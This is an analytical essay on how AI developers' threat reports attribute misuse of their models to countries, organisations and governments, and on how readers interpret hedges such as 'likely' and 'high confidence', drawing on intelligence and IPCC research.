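# How AI developers should express confidence when they say who misused their models

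## What does an AI developer claim when it says who misused its model?

A threat report is an AI developer's public account of misuse it found on its own service and how it responded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish them. In a typical entry, the developer describes a group of accounts, explains what the users did with the model (such as drafting phishing emails or generating hundreds of fake news stories), and reports that it closed the accounts. Most entries also contain an attribution, which is a claim about who was behind the activity. In some attributions the developer claims only that several accounts had the same operator, while in others it names a company, a ministry or a government.

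The practice began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint disclosure in two parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts of five groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. They had mostly used its models for translation, public research and routine coding. The groups' names came from Microsoft. Its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company already tracked more than 300 threat actors, and that its analysts collected the activity from infrastructure they had tied to known groups, then passed it to OpenAI. The attribution to Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, therefore rested on what Microsoft already knew about that group and probably depended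 little on what anyone had typed into ChatGPT.

In many later reports, the developer first finds the accounts itself and then has to work out whose they are. In May 2024 OpenAI turned to covert influence operations, which *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines as attempts to manipulate opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. A year after the first disclosure, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI lab to publish such reports, and OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put the running total at over 40 networks. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers seven areas of harm, from cyberattacks to biology. Google's *GTIG AI Threat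 Tracker* (2026) followed in November and covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

The developer is the first to act on its findings, by banning accounts and adjusting its safeguards, and it also shares them with others. Anthropic sends some cases to the authorities and gives social media platforms and other companies indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as domains and IP addresses, that let them look for the same activity. Anthropic also receives tips. One from OpenAI led it to an operator in Kenya, and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led it to a propagandist in the Central African Republic. Everyone else learns of the attribution from the press, including most of the people whose opinion of a named country or company might change.

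### Five claims inside one attribution

"Who did it" can mean any of the following, and they get harder to establish as the list goes on:

1. These accounts belong together.
2. The operator is in a particular country.
3. The operator is this person.
4. The operator works for this organisation.
5. A government directed the work.

A developer is best placed to claim that certain accounts belong together, because much of the evidence is in its own logs. Anthropic describes about 70 news websites that looked independent of one another. Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks, and all the sites ran behind a single deployment, which investigators traced to one Claude account. Such work produces an activity cluster, which is a set of accounts or incidents that has a label but no identified owner yet. Anthropic's labels begin with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", as in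 GTG-1002, its name for a suspected state-sponsored campaign that it disclosed in November 2025. Even this modest claim can be wrong. One account that Anthropic investigated over a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers behind it, so it would have been a mistake to attribute all its traffic to one person.

The next claim is which country the users were in, and the evidence for it is usually circumstantial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China but not Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China. That seems reasonable,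 but the same evidence shows almost nothing about who employed the users, because a freelancer and an intelligence officer in the same city would use the same characters and work similar hours.

A developer may also identify the people who misused its model without establishing who they worked for. In the case that Anthropic labels GTG-10007, investigators concluded that a group of hackers was probably based in Changsha, in Hunan province. They identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of what the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name anyone the students were working for. They may have had a client, or they may have been building a portfolio.

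To name an organisation, a developer needs evidence that ties the work to it, such as a contract, a branded document or the organisation's own servers. Anthropic traced the 70 websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It saw signs that a customer with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda might be paying, but it could not confirm any customer and found no evidence that a government directed the work. In Bangladesh it found a single operator rotating through 29 accounts to produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. It had no proof that the party had directed or funded any of this. Content that helps a party is weak evidence of the party's involvement, because an unpaid supporter would write much the same thing.

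The last claim on the list, "state-sponsored", means that a government directed, paid or tasked the operator. It goes further than saying that the operator is in a country or serves its interests, and it requires evidence of orders or money. Anthropic had some evidence of this kind for an operation that targeted the Muslim Brotherhood and that it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator's standing instructions to the model named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. In the case of a network that promoted an exiled Iranian opposition group, the investigators found references to the group's leaders and to a committee that approved content. They judged central tasking likely but said they could not verify how much control the centre had.

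The later claims deserve more caution because they can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose that each of the five has a 90% chance of being true, given that all the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. In real cases, a later claim does not always depend on every earlier one. For example, a payment record from a ministry could establish that a government directed the misuse, even if the person typing remains unidentified. But when the claim about a government depends on the claim about a person, it cannot be more probable than that claim.

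Claims can also move along the list when others retell them. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had banned an account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) changed this to "accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement", leaving out the individual. Reuters had some basis for this, because a few sentences later OpenAI itself wrote that the user's status reports suggested Chinese law enforcement had launched an operation against the Japanese prime minister. But OpenAI linked the account only to an individual associated with law enforcement, which is a weaker claim than linking it to law enforcement itself.

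Correctly identifying a user does not establish what that user intended. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a sham research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control. The centre's local staff did real research and, according to OpenAI's evidence, did not know whom they were doing it for. An investigator could correctly identify all of them and still be wrong to call them propagandists. Anthropic made a similar distinction about the biologists in its September 2026 report, whose work on viruses and toxins could serve medicine or weapons. It withheld their names and wrote that it did not assert that they intended harm.

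### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, while analytic confidence is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. Suppose two neighbours each put the chance of rain this afternoon at 70%, one after studying the radar and two forecasts that agree, the other after glancing out of the window. They give the same likelihood, but the first has higher analytic confidence. A new forecast of dry weather would barely change the first neighbour's estimate, but might bring the second's down to 30%. Confidence can also be high when the likelihood is low. A neighbour who sees no rain on the radar for two hundred miles around can put the chance of rain at 5% with high confidence.

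Intelligence agencies rate confidence as low, moderate or high, separately from likelihood, which some of them express in words tied to percentage ranges. Threat reports use both kinds of language, and it helps to check which claim each word qualifies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts "likely originating from China" that supported "apparent" covert operations. "Likely" qualifies where the accounts came from, and "apparent" qualifies the purpose they served. In a case about the surveillance and recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic assessed "with low confidence" that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body acting directly. The low confidence was about the operator's relationship to state security and not about whether the Chinese state had any role, since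 Anthropic described the operation without reservation as aligned with the Chinese government.

### What the developer can see

A developer works mainly from its own records. These include what users typed and uploaded and what the model returned, often with code, internal manuals and the standing instructions for automated pipelines. The developer also has account details, payment methods, IP addresses and times of use. Much of this is missing if a customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the developer does not keep the content. Anthropic found one platform, for virologists in regions Anthropic does not serve, that used such an arrangement to hide their questions.

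Users can be frank in what they write to a chatbot, and few outside investigators get to read it. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on their country, then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was. People also use chatbots for office work, such as reporting to superiors. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which revealed information about campaigns that no one had previously attributed to Russia.

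What users tell a model about themselves and their work may be untrue. OpenAI relied mainly on what scammers had entered to estimate the takings of a romance scam in Cambodia, and warned that it could not independently verify their figures. A team in Russia that was building software for attack drones said the Ministry of Defence was among its funders. Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers. People exaggerate to their bosses and customers, and there is no obvious reason for them to be more truthful with a chatbot.

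An AI developer can directly see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic writes of influence operations in its September 2026 report, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." A social media company usually notices such an operation when its posts are already circulating. The AI developer may see it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and writing the material, but it depends on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened next. In the case it linked to the Emirates, Anthropic could read the testimony that the operator had ghost-written for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, but could not confirm that the testimony had reached its audience.

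The developer sees just as little of whoever gave the orders. Users can receive instructions in a meeting, by phone or on another company's chat service, and the decisions may already be made before they prompt the model. The propagandist in the Central African Republic worked from reused templates, which Anthropic took as a sign that most of the planning had happened before any prompt. Some users do part of their work on a rival developer's model, where only the rival can see it.

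Sometimes the records identify the wrong party. An API key is the credential that lets a customer's software call the model, and anyone who uses a stolen key appears in the logs as its owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. Until someone discovers the theft, the account, payment and network data all suggest that the key's owner was responsible.

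### What a wrong claim costs

An overstated claim first harms whoever it names. A small company wrongly called a front for a foreign government may lose its customers and its bank, and it can hardly rebut evidence in someone else's logs. A wrongly named student may lose a career. Defenders who believe the claim prepare for the wrong opponent, and a government that repeats it has accused another state on a private company's word. The developer suffers later, when readers discount its next report. It may notice little of this harm at the time, particularly if the party it names is a competitor, as in Anthropic's accusations that Chinese AI labs covertly harvested Claude's output to train their own models.

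Understatement mostly hurts the targets. A Uyghur journalist abroad who learns that "a China-based user" has been collecting material on the diaspora press will take some precautions, but would have reason to take more, and to worry about relatives in Xinjiang, if told that the client is state security. The sponsor benefits, because firms selling influence operations give their clients plausible deniability, as Anthropic observes, and a report that names only the contractor when the evidence also implicates the client preserves it. Understatement is also harder to notice, because an unnamed sponsor will not complain.

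The two risks matter more for some decisions than for others. To ban an account, a developer needs to know that the account broke its rules, but not who was using it. Anthropic closed the account of a user in China who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, although it said it could not attribute the activity to a specific entity. A social media platform can likewise remove a network of fake profiles based on the technical links between them. But sanctions, prosecutions and diplomatic protests require a name, and supporting them is a developer's main reason to go beyond the cluster and risk naming the wrong party.

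## How do current threat reports express certainty?

When developers go beyond the cluster and write about where an operator was or whom the operator worked for, they hedge with a few terms, such as "likely", "suspected", "linked to", "aligned" and "consistent with". Some of these express how probable a claim is, while others describe a relationship, such as the one between a contractor and a ministry, without giving a probability. The four companies that publish most of these reports use the terms differently from one another.

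| Developer | Terms for actor and location | What it defines | Likelihood and confidence | Room for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | "China-based", "Iran-nexus", "state-aligned", "linked to" | Its GTG labels and a scale for an operation's reach, but no word for certainty | Uses both ("likely", "with medium confidence"), but on different claims | Weighs a contractor against a state body in two Chinese surveillance cases |
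| OpenAI, February 2026 | "likely originated in Russia", "linked to" | The same scale for reach, but no word for certainty | Likelihood only ("likely", "very likely") | Concedes that some requests resembled ordinary recruitment in one case |
| Google, May 2026 | "suspected Russia-nexus", "associated with" | Its UNC labels, for "uncategorized" clusters | "Suspected" expresses likelihood | An UNC label leaves the group's identity open |
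| Microsoft | Group names such as Forest Blizzard | The country or type of actor behind each name | Requires high confidence before it gives a group a permanent name | A "Storm" label leaves the group's origin open |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in these reports what probability they mean by "likely" or what evidence they require for "high confidence". Both are more careful about how far influence operations spread, which they rate on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. OpenAI put two operations "towards the low end of Category 4" because news sites had carried their articles. A reader can look up what Category 4 requires and dispute the rating, but can't do the same with a judgment such as "likely originated in Russia".

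### Names that contain a claim

Microsoft publishes its naming scheme for threat groups. The second word of each name stands for a country or a type of actor, such as Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, and Sleet for North Korea. A cluster of uncertain origin is called "Storm" followed by a number until Microsoft's analysts have high confidence about the operator's origin or identity. Readers who know the scheme can tell that Microsoft considers Forest Blizzard a Russian state group, but they can't tell from the name how close that judgment was.

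Anthropic describes its GTG labels only as internal designators, but the first digit probably stands for a country. In the company's September 2026 report, labels beginning with 1 all belong to Chinese cases, those beginning with 2 to Russian cases and those beginning with 3 to Iranian cases. The digit probably doesn't indicate a state sponsor, because a commercial dating-app studio in China has a 1 and a team of Russian freelancers has a 2. Without a key, a reader who notices the pattern could easily take it as a claim of state sponsorship.

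Google's labels come from Mandiant, a security company it bought in 2022. The May 2026 edition of Google's tracker draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini, so Google can sometimes match what a user typed with what a hacker did on a victim's network. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports a case from the September 2026 edition, in which Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group, of running AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into. Google could be wrong that UNC6508 was responsible or that the group is linked to China. SiliconANGLE hedges both judgements, with "suspected activity" and "an alleged China-linked group", but the headline of Ticong's article hedges neither.

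### Words for a relationship

Anthropic often uses the word "aligned", but its meaning varies a lot. Anthropic calls three Iranian accounts "state-aligned" although it found that each user worked within or on behalf of a named state propaganda institution. It also calls the operation against Uyghurs in Syria "PRC government-aligned" (PRC is the People's Republic of China), although it had only low confidence about the operator's tie to the state. In Kenya, it found a single user mass-producing tweets in praise of a minister. It calls that network "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition" and adds that it found no evidence of government involvement. The same word therefore covers someone who works for a state institution and someone whose tweets happen to suit the government. The evidence supports a claim about an organisation in the Iranian cases, but little more than a claim about a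 country in the Kenyan case.

"Linked to" has the same problem, even when the evidence for the link is good. OpenAI banned accounts that it says were linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Rybar's channels had posted text from these accounts, and one user had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients. OpenAI states this link without a hedge, but writes only that "at least some of the accounts likely originated in Russia". It was surer of the organisation than of the country, although the organisation is usually harder to identify. That makes sense, because a user can hide a location with a VPN but cannot easily hide that a well-known channel keeps publishing the user's drafts. But "linked" leaves unclear whether these people were Rybar's staff, its contractors or outsiders who supplied it with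 material.

### Four Anthropic cases

Anthropic's wording varies most in four cases where it knew quite different things about the operator.

In GTG-20006, under the heading "Russian espionage", Anthropic describes hackers who used AI to run phishing and malware campaigns against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. One of them spoke Russian and went by "JackPoterz". Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments say is part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

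"Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not rule something out. A Russian speaker who breaks into the mailboxes of drone manufacturers and scans Ukrainian government systems could work for the SVR, Russian military intelligence, or a contractor that sells to both. Anthropic does not discuss these alternatives or give a probability. It is also unclear how much its judgement relied on public reporting. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, hijacking hotel WiFi to send guests to pages carrying malware. If Anthropic's investigators used reporting of this kind to recognise the group, their agreement with it adds little evidence.

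Anthropic's other evidence is that the operator's tradecraft and targets are "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". Yet Anthropic argues in the same report that, because AI has made advanced methods available to almost anyone, sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Insofar as tradecraft means skill, it should therefore count for less than it used to, which leaves the choice of targets as the main evidence of the two. The wording supports a claim that one operation with a Russian-speaking member was behind the activity, and it gives some reason to suspect the Russian state. Elsewhere in the report, though, Anthropic calls what is apparently the same group "a state espionage operator", without hedging.

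In the anti-torpedo case, GTG-17001, Anthropic assesses that the user "was associated with a Chinese defense industry manufacturer", but also writes that it "cannot attribute the activity to a specific entity or actor". These statements are compatible if the first is about the kind of organisation and the second is about which one. The user was writing a specification for a fire-control system and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, with the Chinese navy as the intended customer, and such documents point to the defence industry without identifying a company.

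"Associated with" could describe several relationships. Anthropic explains that the user wrote the specification to win a Chinese manufacturer's approval, so the user might have been an employee seeking sign-off from management, or a supplier or consultant hoping for a contract. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, which Anthropic evidently did not believe. The wording therefore supports a claim about the country and a description of the organisation, but not naming the organisation. It also does not support a claim that the government directed the work, since companies often write proposals for a navy that has not asked for them.

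Anthropic judges that GTG-27005, the Russian team that was building software for attack drones, was "a small, specialized freelance team" and "not a Russian state entity". This fits the records of the team's nine accounts, eight of which its members used only for ordinary freelance work. But a reader might infer that the team had no state funding, while the team itself made unverified claims of funding from the Ministry of Defence and two technology programmes, the Advanced Research Foundation and the National Technology Initiative.

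A state can sponsor a team that is not a state entity. If the ministry did pay for the drone software, the team would be both freelance and state-sponsored. Anthropic's wording is accurate and supports a claim about the country and a description of the team, but it leaves the government's role open. A hurried reader could take "not a Russian state entity" to mean that the Russian state was not involved. Anthropic also hedges unevenly, first calling the team "likely freelance" and later dropping the "likely" without reporting further evidence in between.

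Anthropic names the organisation behind GTG-54002, the network of about 70 fake news sites, without hedging. It writes that "we traced the operation to LKM Company", a French agency. It is less certain about the agency's customers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, including 318 about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically took its government's side, but Anthropic writes only that the activity "might reflect the interests of one or more customers".

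In the same case, however, Anthropic writes that the network changed its politics "based on whoever was paying at the time", which states as fact that somebody was paying. The published support for this seems to be the pattern of the articles themselves, and that pattern has at least one other explanation. Anthropic found that the operators had designed the articles to raise the sites' rankings in search engines. An advertising agency might want a stock of highly ranked sites for its ordinary business, and slanting the same story in opposite directions could attract different audiences to them. Paying customers may still be the better explanation, particularly given how closely the Congolese articles followed one side, but it is an inference and the wording should show that.

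Anthropic twice uses the phrase "no evidence of direction by any government". This is some evidence against government direction, because the investigators had access to the account and would probably have noticed instructions from an official. But a deal the agency made by phone would leave no trace in Claude's logs. The wording therefore supports the claim about LKM Company but does little to settle whether there was a government sponsor.

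### Where Anthropic rates its confidence

Anthropic explicitly rates its confidence in some of its attributions. An operation it labels GTG-14022 used Claude to write briefings for Chinese officials about dissidents and the foreign press. Anthropic has "medium confidence" that the operator was a contractor rather than a state body, and considers the contractor's clients "likely connected" to state security or to the party's propaganda and influence apparatus. It has "high confidence" that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor. These separate ratings are more informative than a single hedge over the whole case because they show that Anthropic was surer about which accounts belonged together than about who employed the operator.

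Still, each of these claims gets either a likelihood word or a confidence rating, but never both. "Medium confidence" that the operator was a contractor could go with a probability of 60% or of 85%. The same is true of the other attributions that Anthropic rates, including its "high confidence" attributions of illicit distillation (covertly harvesting Claude's output to train other models) to Chinese AI labs. Anthropic seems to use the ratings in place of likelihoods. If so, a reader cannot tell a claim that is probably true but rests on thin evidence from one that Anthropic has investigated thoroughly and still finds doubtful.

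Readers also need to know which claim a confidence rating covers. In a case about Russian state media (GTG-24015), Anthropic has high confidence that Russian state outlets published or broadcast four users' work. Its investigators could check this against public material, and one post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly. High confidence seems justified there, but it applies to where the text went, not to who ordered it. In a case about an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, Anthropic's heading calls the operation "UAE-directed", while the text beneath links it "with high confidence to UAE government officials". A link to officials is a weaker claim than direction by their government. Anthropic had further evidence of direction, such as the officials named as recipients, but its high-confidence rating does not cover that claim.

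Some of the strongest claims in threat reports have no confidence rating. Anthropic writes of the propagandist in the Central African Republic, "This was a Russian state-directed covert operation". That conclusion relies on two judgements that Anthropic presents as assessments: that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary network, and that Politology had come under the SVR's control in late 2023. The user's coordination with Russian state broadcasters provides some independent support, but Anthropic does not explain how much the conclusion depends on it.

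Hedges can also disappear within a single case. In its account of surveillance by Chinese security bodies, Anthropic writes that it believes one operator "is associated with a municipal cyber police unit". A few paragraphs later, its list of key findings drops the hedge: "A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code". Busy journalists and officials are likely to read the list first.

### OpenAI's "likely" and "appears"

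OpenAI uses likelihood words mostly for location, saying that activity "likely" or "very likely" originated in a country. This wording supports a claim only about the country. OpenAI evidently distinguishes between the two terms, because its February 2026 report used both for one campaign, which defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader from Russia whom Argentine authorities had arrested. Parts of the campaign "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and other parts "likely" originated in Argentina and Kazakhstan. Facebook's public page settings showed that people in the first three countries managed the campaign's pages, which may be why OpenAI was more confident about those countries.

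That rule does not hold elsewhere in the report. OpenAI also investigated an account that wrote articles praising Russia for African audiences. Facebook's settings listed Russia among the locations of the people managing the operation's pages, and the user pasted in instructions in Russian from a manager, but OpenAI still chose "likely". The settings also listed Ukraine, which may have made the analysts more cautious. OpenAI judged that two scam operations "very likely" originated in Cambodia. In one, some users had identified themselves as scam workers there and had asked for tax advice with "scammer" as their occupation. In the other, the only support OpenAI gives for the location is that the activity fits public reporting about scam centres in the country. The analysts may have had good reasons that they did not publish, but a reader cannot work out the standard from the examples.

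OpenAI does not rate its analytic confidence in that report, but it often describes what it could and could not check, which gives readers some of the same information. One user claimed that Chinese operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. OpenAI found an X account that had posted such an obituary in August 2023, the month in which Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the rumour spreading. OpenAI wrote that the account "closely resembles" what the user had described, but that the match was not enough to tie the account directly to a particular operation. A similar caveat would make Anthropic's "consistent with" in the Midnight Blizzard case clearer.

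OpenAI's other common hedge, "appears", is ambiguous because it can mean either that something is probably true or that it was made to look true. OpenAI writes that China's covert campaign against its critics "appears to be large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", which means that OpenAI thinks it probably is. It also writes that comments from the Rybar-linked accounts went out through profiles that "appeared to originate from different parts of the world", which probably means that they only looked that way. The context usually makes the meaning clear. But when Antoniuk reported in August 2026 that Russian operatives appeared to control a research centre in Latin America, readers had to decide whether this meant that they probably did or only that they gave that impression. "Probably controlled" would have removed the doubt.

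OpenAI is more cautious when it discusses an innocent explanation. The users who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy had asked for help with invitations to American officials and with installing face-swapping software. OpenAI concedes that the requests sometimes looked like plausible recruitment or ordinary software installation, but concludes that the fake company and the users' interest in geopolitics indicate "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment". It compares the emails to a foreign intelligence service's approach, but does not claim that an intelligence service sent them. Readers who disagree can at least see which facts OpenAI thought counted against the innocent explanation.

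### Facebook's policy of 2018

Platform companies faced the same problem before AI developers did. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts that were working together under false identities, but declined to name who was behind them. Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, explained the decision in *How Much Can Companies Know About Who's Behind Cyber Threats?* (2018). He separated the question of who operated the accounts from whether they had a real-world sponsor, such as a government. To describe the degree of state involvement, he used a ten-step scale by the researcher Jason Healey, which runs from attacks that a state tries to stop to attacks by people fully integrated into its own forces. The terms "linked", "aligned" and "nexus" could each refer to several steps on that scale.

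The post also listed the kinds of evidence a company might use: political motives, coordination between accounts, the operators' tools and methods, and technical forensics. Facebook would not comment publicly on the political motives of states, because it lacked the human sources and intercepted communications that intelligence agencies use to judge them. The removed accounts had some similarities to those of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that Facebook held responsible for much of the abuse around the 2016 American election. But Stamos judged the technical evidence too weak for a high-confidence attribution, and Facebook gave the evidence it had to American law enforcement.

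Anthropic is more willing to argue from motive. To support its attribution in the Uyghur case, it points out that the operation's "collection priorities align with those of PRC state security", an argument of a kind that Facebook had ruled out for itself. Anthropic has better grounds for it than Facebook would have had, because its investigators could read the operator's own documents. These included bids for surveillance contracts and brochures aimed at Chinese government offices, which are evidence of a commercial relationship as well as a shared interest. The match in priorities adds less, because anyone hoping to sell information to Chinese state security would collect the same things.

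## What do readers take "likely" and "high confidence" to mean?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't define "likely" or "high confidence", so readers have to guess how probable an attribution is. Since the middle of the last century, intelligence officers and psychologists have studied how people interpret such terms, mostly in forecasts and statements about the climate. They found that people interpret the same word very differently, but differ less when a number is printed next to it.

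### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent's own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their lowest figure was 20 to 80 and their highest was 80 to 20.

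Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that gave probabilities for five expressions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The others were "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym for "probable", so on this chart OpenAI's "likely originated in Russia" would mean a probability of roughly 63% to 87%.

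Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it. He called his more serious opponents "poets", because they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of how probable something was. He admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

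Kent also discussed several expressions that are now common in threat reports. He disliked "appears", "suggests" and "indicates" because they hide who is making the judgement and rarely come with reasons. He noticed that photo-interpreters used "suspect" when they had some evidence of what a site was for but not enough to identify it with any certainty. A reader with that training might take Google's "suspected Russia-nexus" as little more than a lead, while a journalist might take it as a probable finding.

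Two hedges in one sentence raise another problem. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it likely" would strictly mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Writers almost never intend this, and Kent would have counted only "likely".

NATO intelligence analysts later tested how military readers interpreted such phrases. They showed 23 officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general, sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the qualifier, such as "highly likely" or "we believe". The officers wrote down the probability they would assign to each sentence if they read it in an intelligence article. They mostly agreed about "better than even", but for many other phrases their answers varied greatly. The officers knew Kent's chart but evidently did not use it. The sample is too small to show how common each reading was, but it shows that experience and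 knowledge of the chart were not enough to produce agreement.

Even people who write a sentence together can disagree about what it means. One intelligence analyst wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". The analyst and a colleague who had helped prepare the statement believed they agreed until they put numbers on it. The analyst meant a 30% chance, and the colleague 80%.

### Climate reports

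The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns a probability range to each of its likelihood terms. "Likely" means more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Researchers can therefore measure how far a reader's interpretation is from the IPCC's definition.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities the authors could have meant. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's official table of probability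 ranges at any time. The rest saw a range printed beside each term, with some volunteers shown the official ranges and others shown narrower ones.

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the text gave a numerical range beside the words, the medians were 24% and 17%. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, so many people still gave a figure that contradicted the range printed in front of them.

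Access to the table helped much less. Only 6% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official range, compared with 3% of those without it. Readers did notice how precise the printed numbers were. Their own ranges for "very likely" were typically 11 points wide when the sentence gave a narrow range, and 23 points wide when it gave the official one.

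The pattern held in other countries. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported a study with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised the results from almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the official ranges were only in a separate table, 19% of estimates for "very likely" were consistent with them. Printing the range beside the term raised this to 37%. For "likely", the figure rose from 38% to 48%.

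If people read threat reports in the same way, they will take both strong claims and denials as weaker than the developer meant. A developer that calls it "very unlikely" that a government directed an operation may mean a 5% chance, while many readers continue to suspect the government.

Translation could add to the confusion, because threat reports often concern Chinese, Russian or Iranian operations and journalists in those countries cover them. Researchers who compared how British and Chinese readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms found that the Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were further from the official ranges. According to Budescu, printing the numbers beside the words made interpretations more similar across languages.

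Another remedy is to change the official ranges to fit the way people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) asked people what they meant by each term in daily life and placed the boundaries between terms where they would get the most agreement. They derived the boundaries for the four climate terms from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of the British and Australian estimates were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But people use "very likely" loosely, so a scale that follows ordinary usage gives it a wide range and makes it harder to express near-certainty in a word.

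### Sentences from intelligence reports

Threat reports resemble intelligence reports more than they resemble climate assessments. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed eight statements from published American intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, in one of four formats. One statement said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The American standard gives "likely" a range of 55–80%, and its ranges do not overlap, unlike the IPCC's.

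The team's main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official range, divided by the total span of the two. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, which is an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
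|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the official table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range visible on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the table clicked on it. Those who did averaged only 44% overlap, probably because they typically looked up just two of the eight statements. A developer that published a glossary but left its reports unchanged could therefore expect only a small improvement.

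This measure is flawed because it gives a low score to a reader who names a narrow range inside the official one. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) analysed the same data with a measure that does not penalise such readers. Agreement was higher in every format, but the advantage of the brackets remained.

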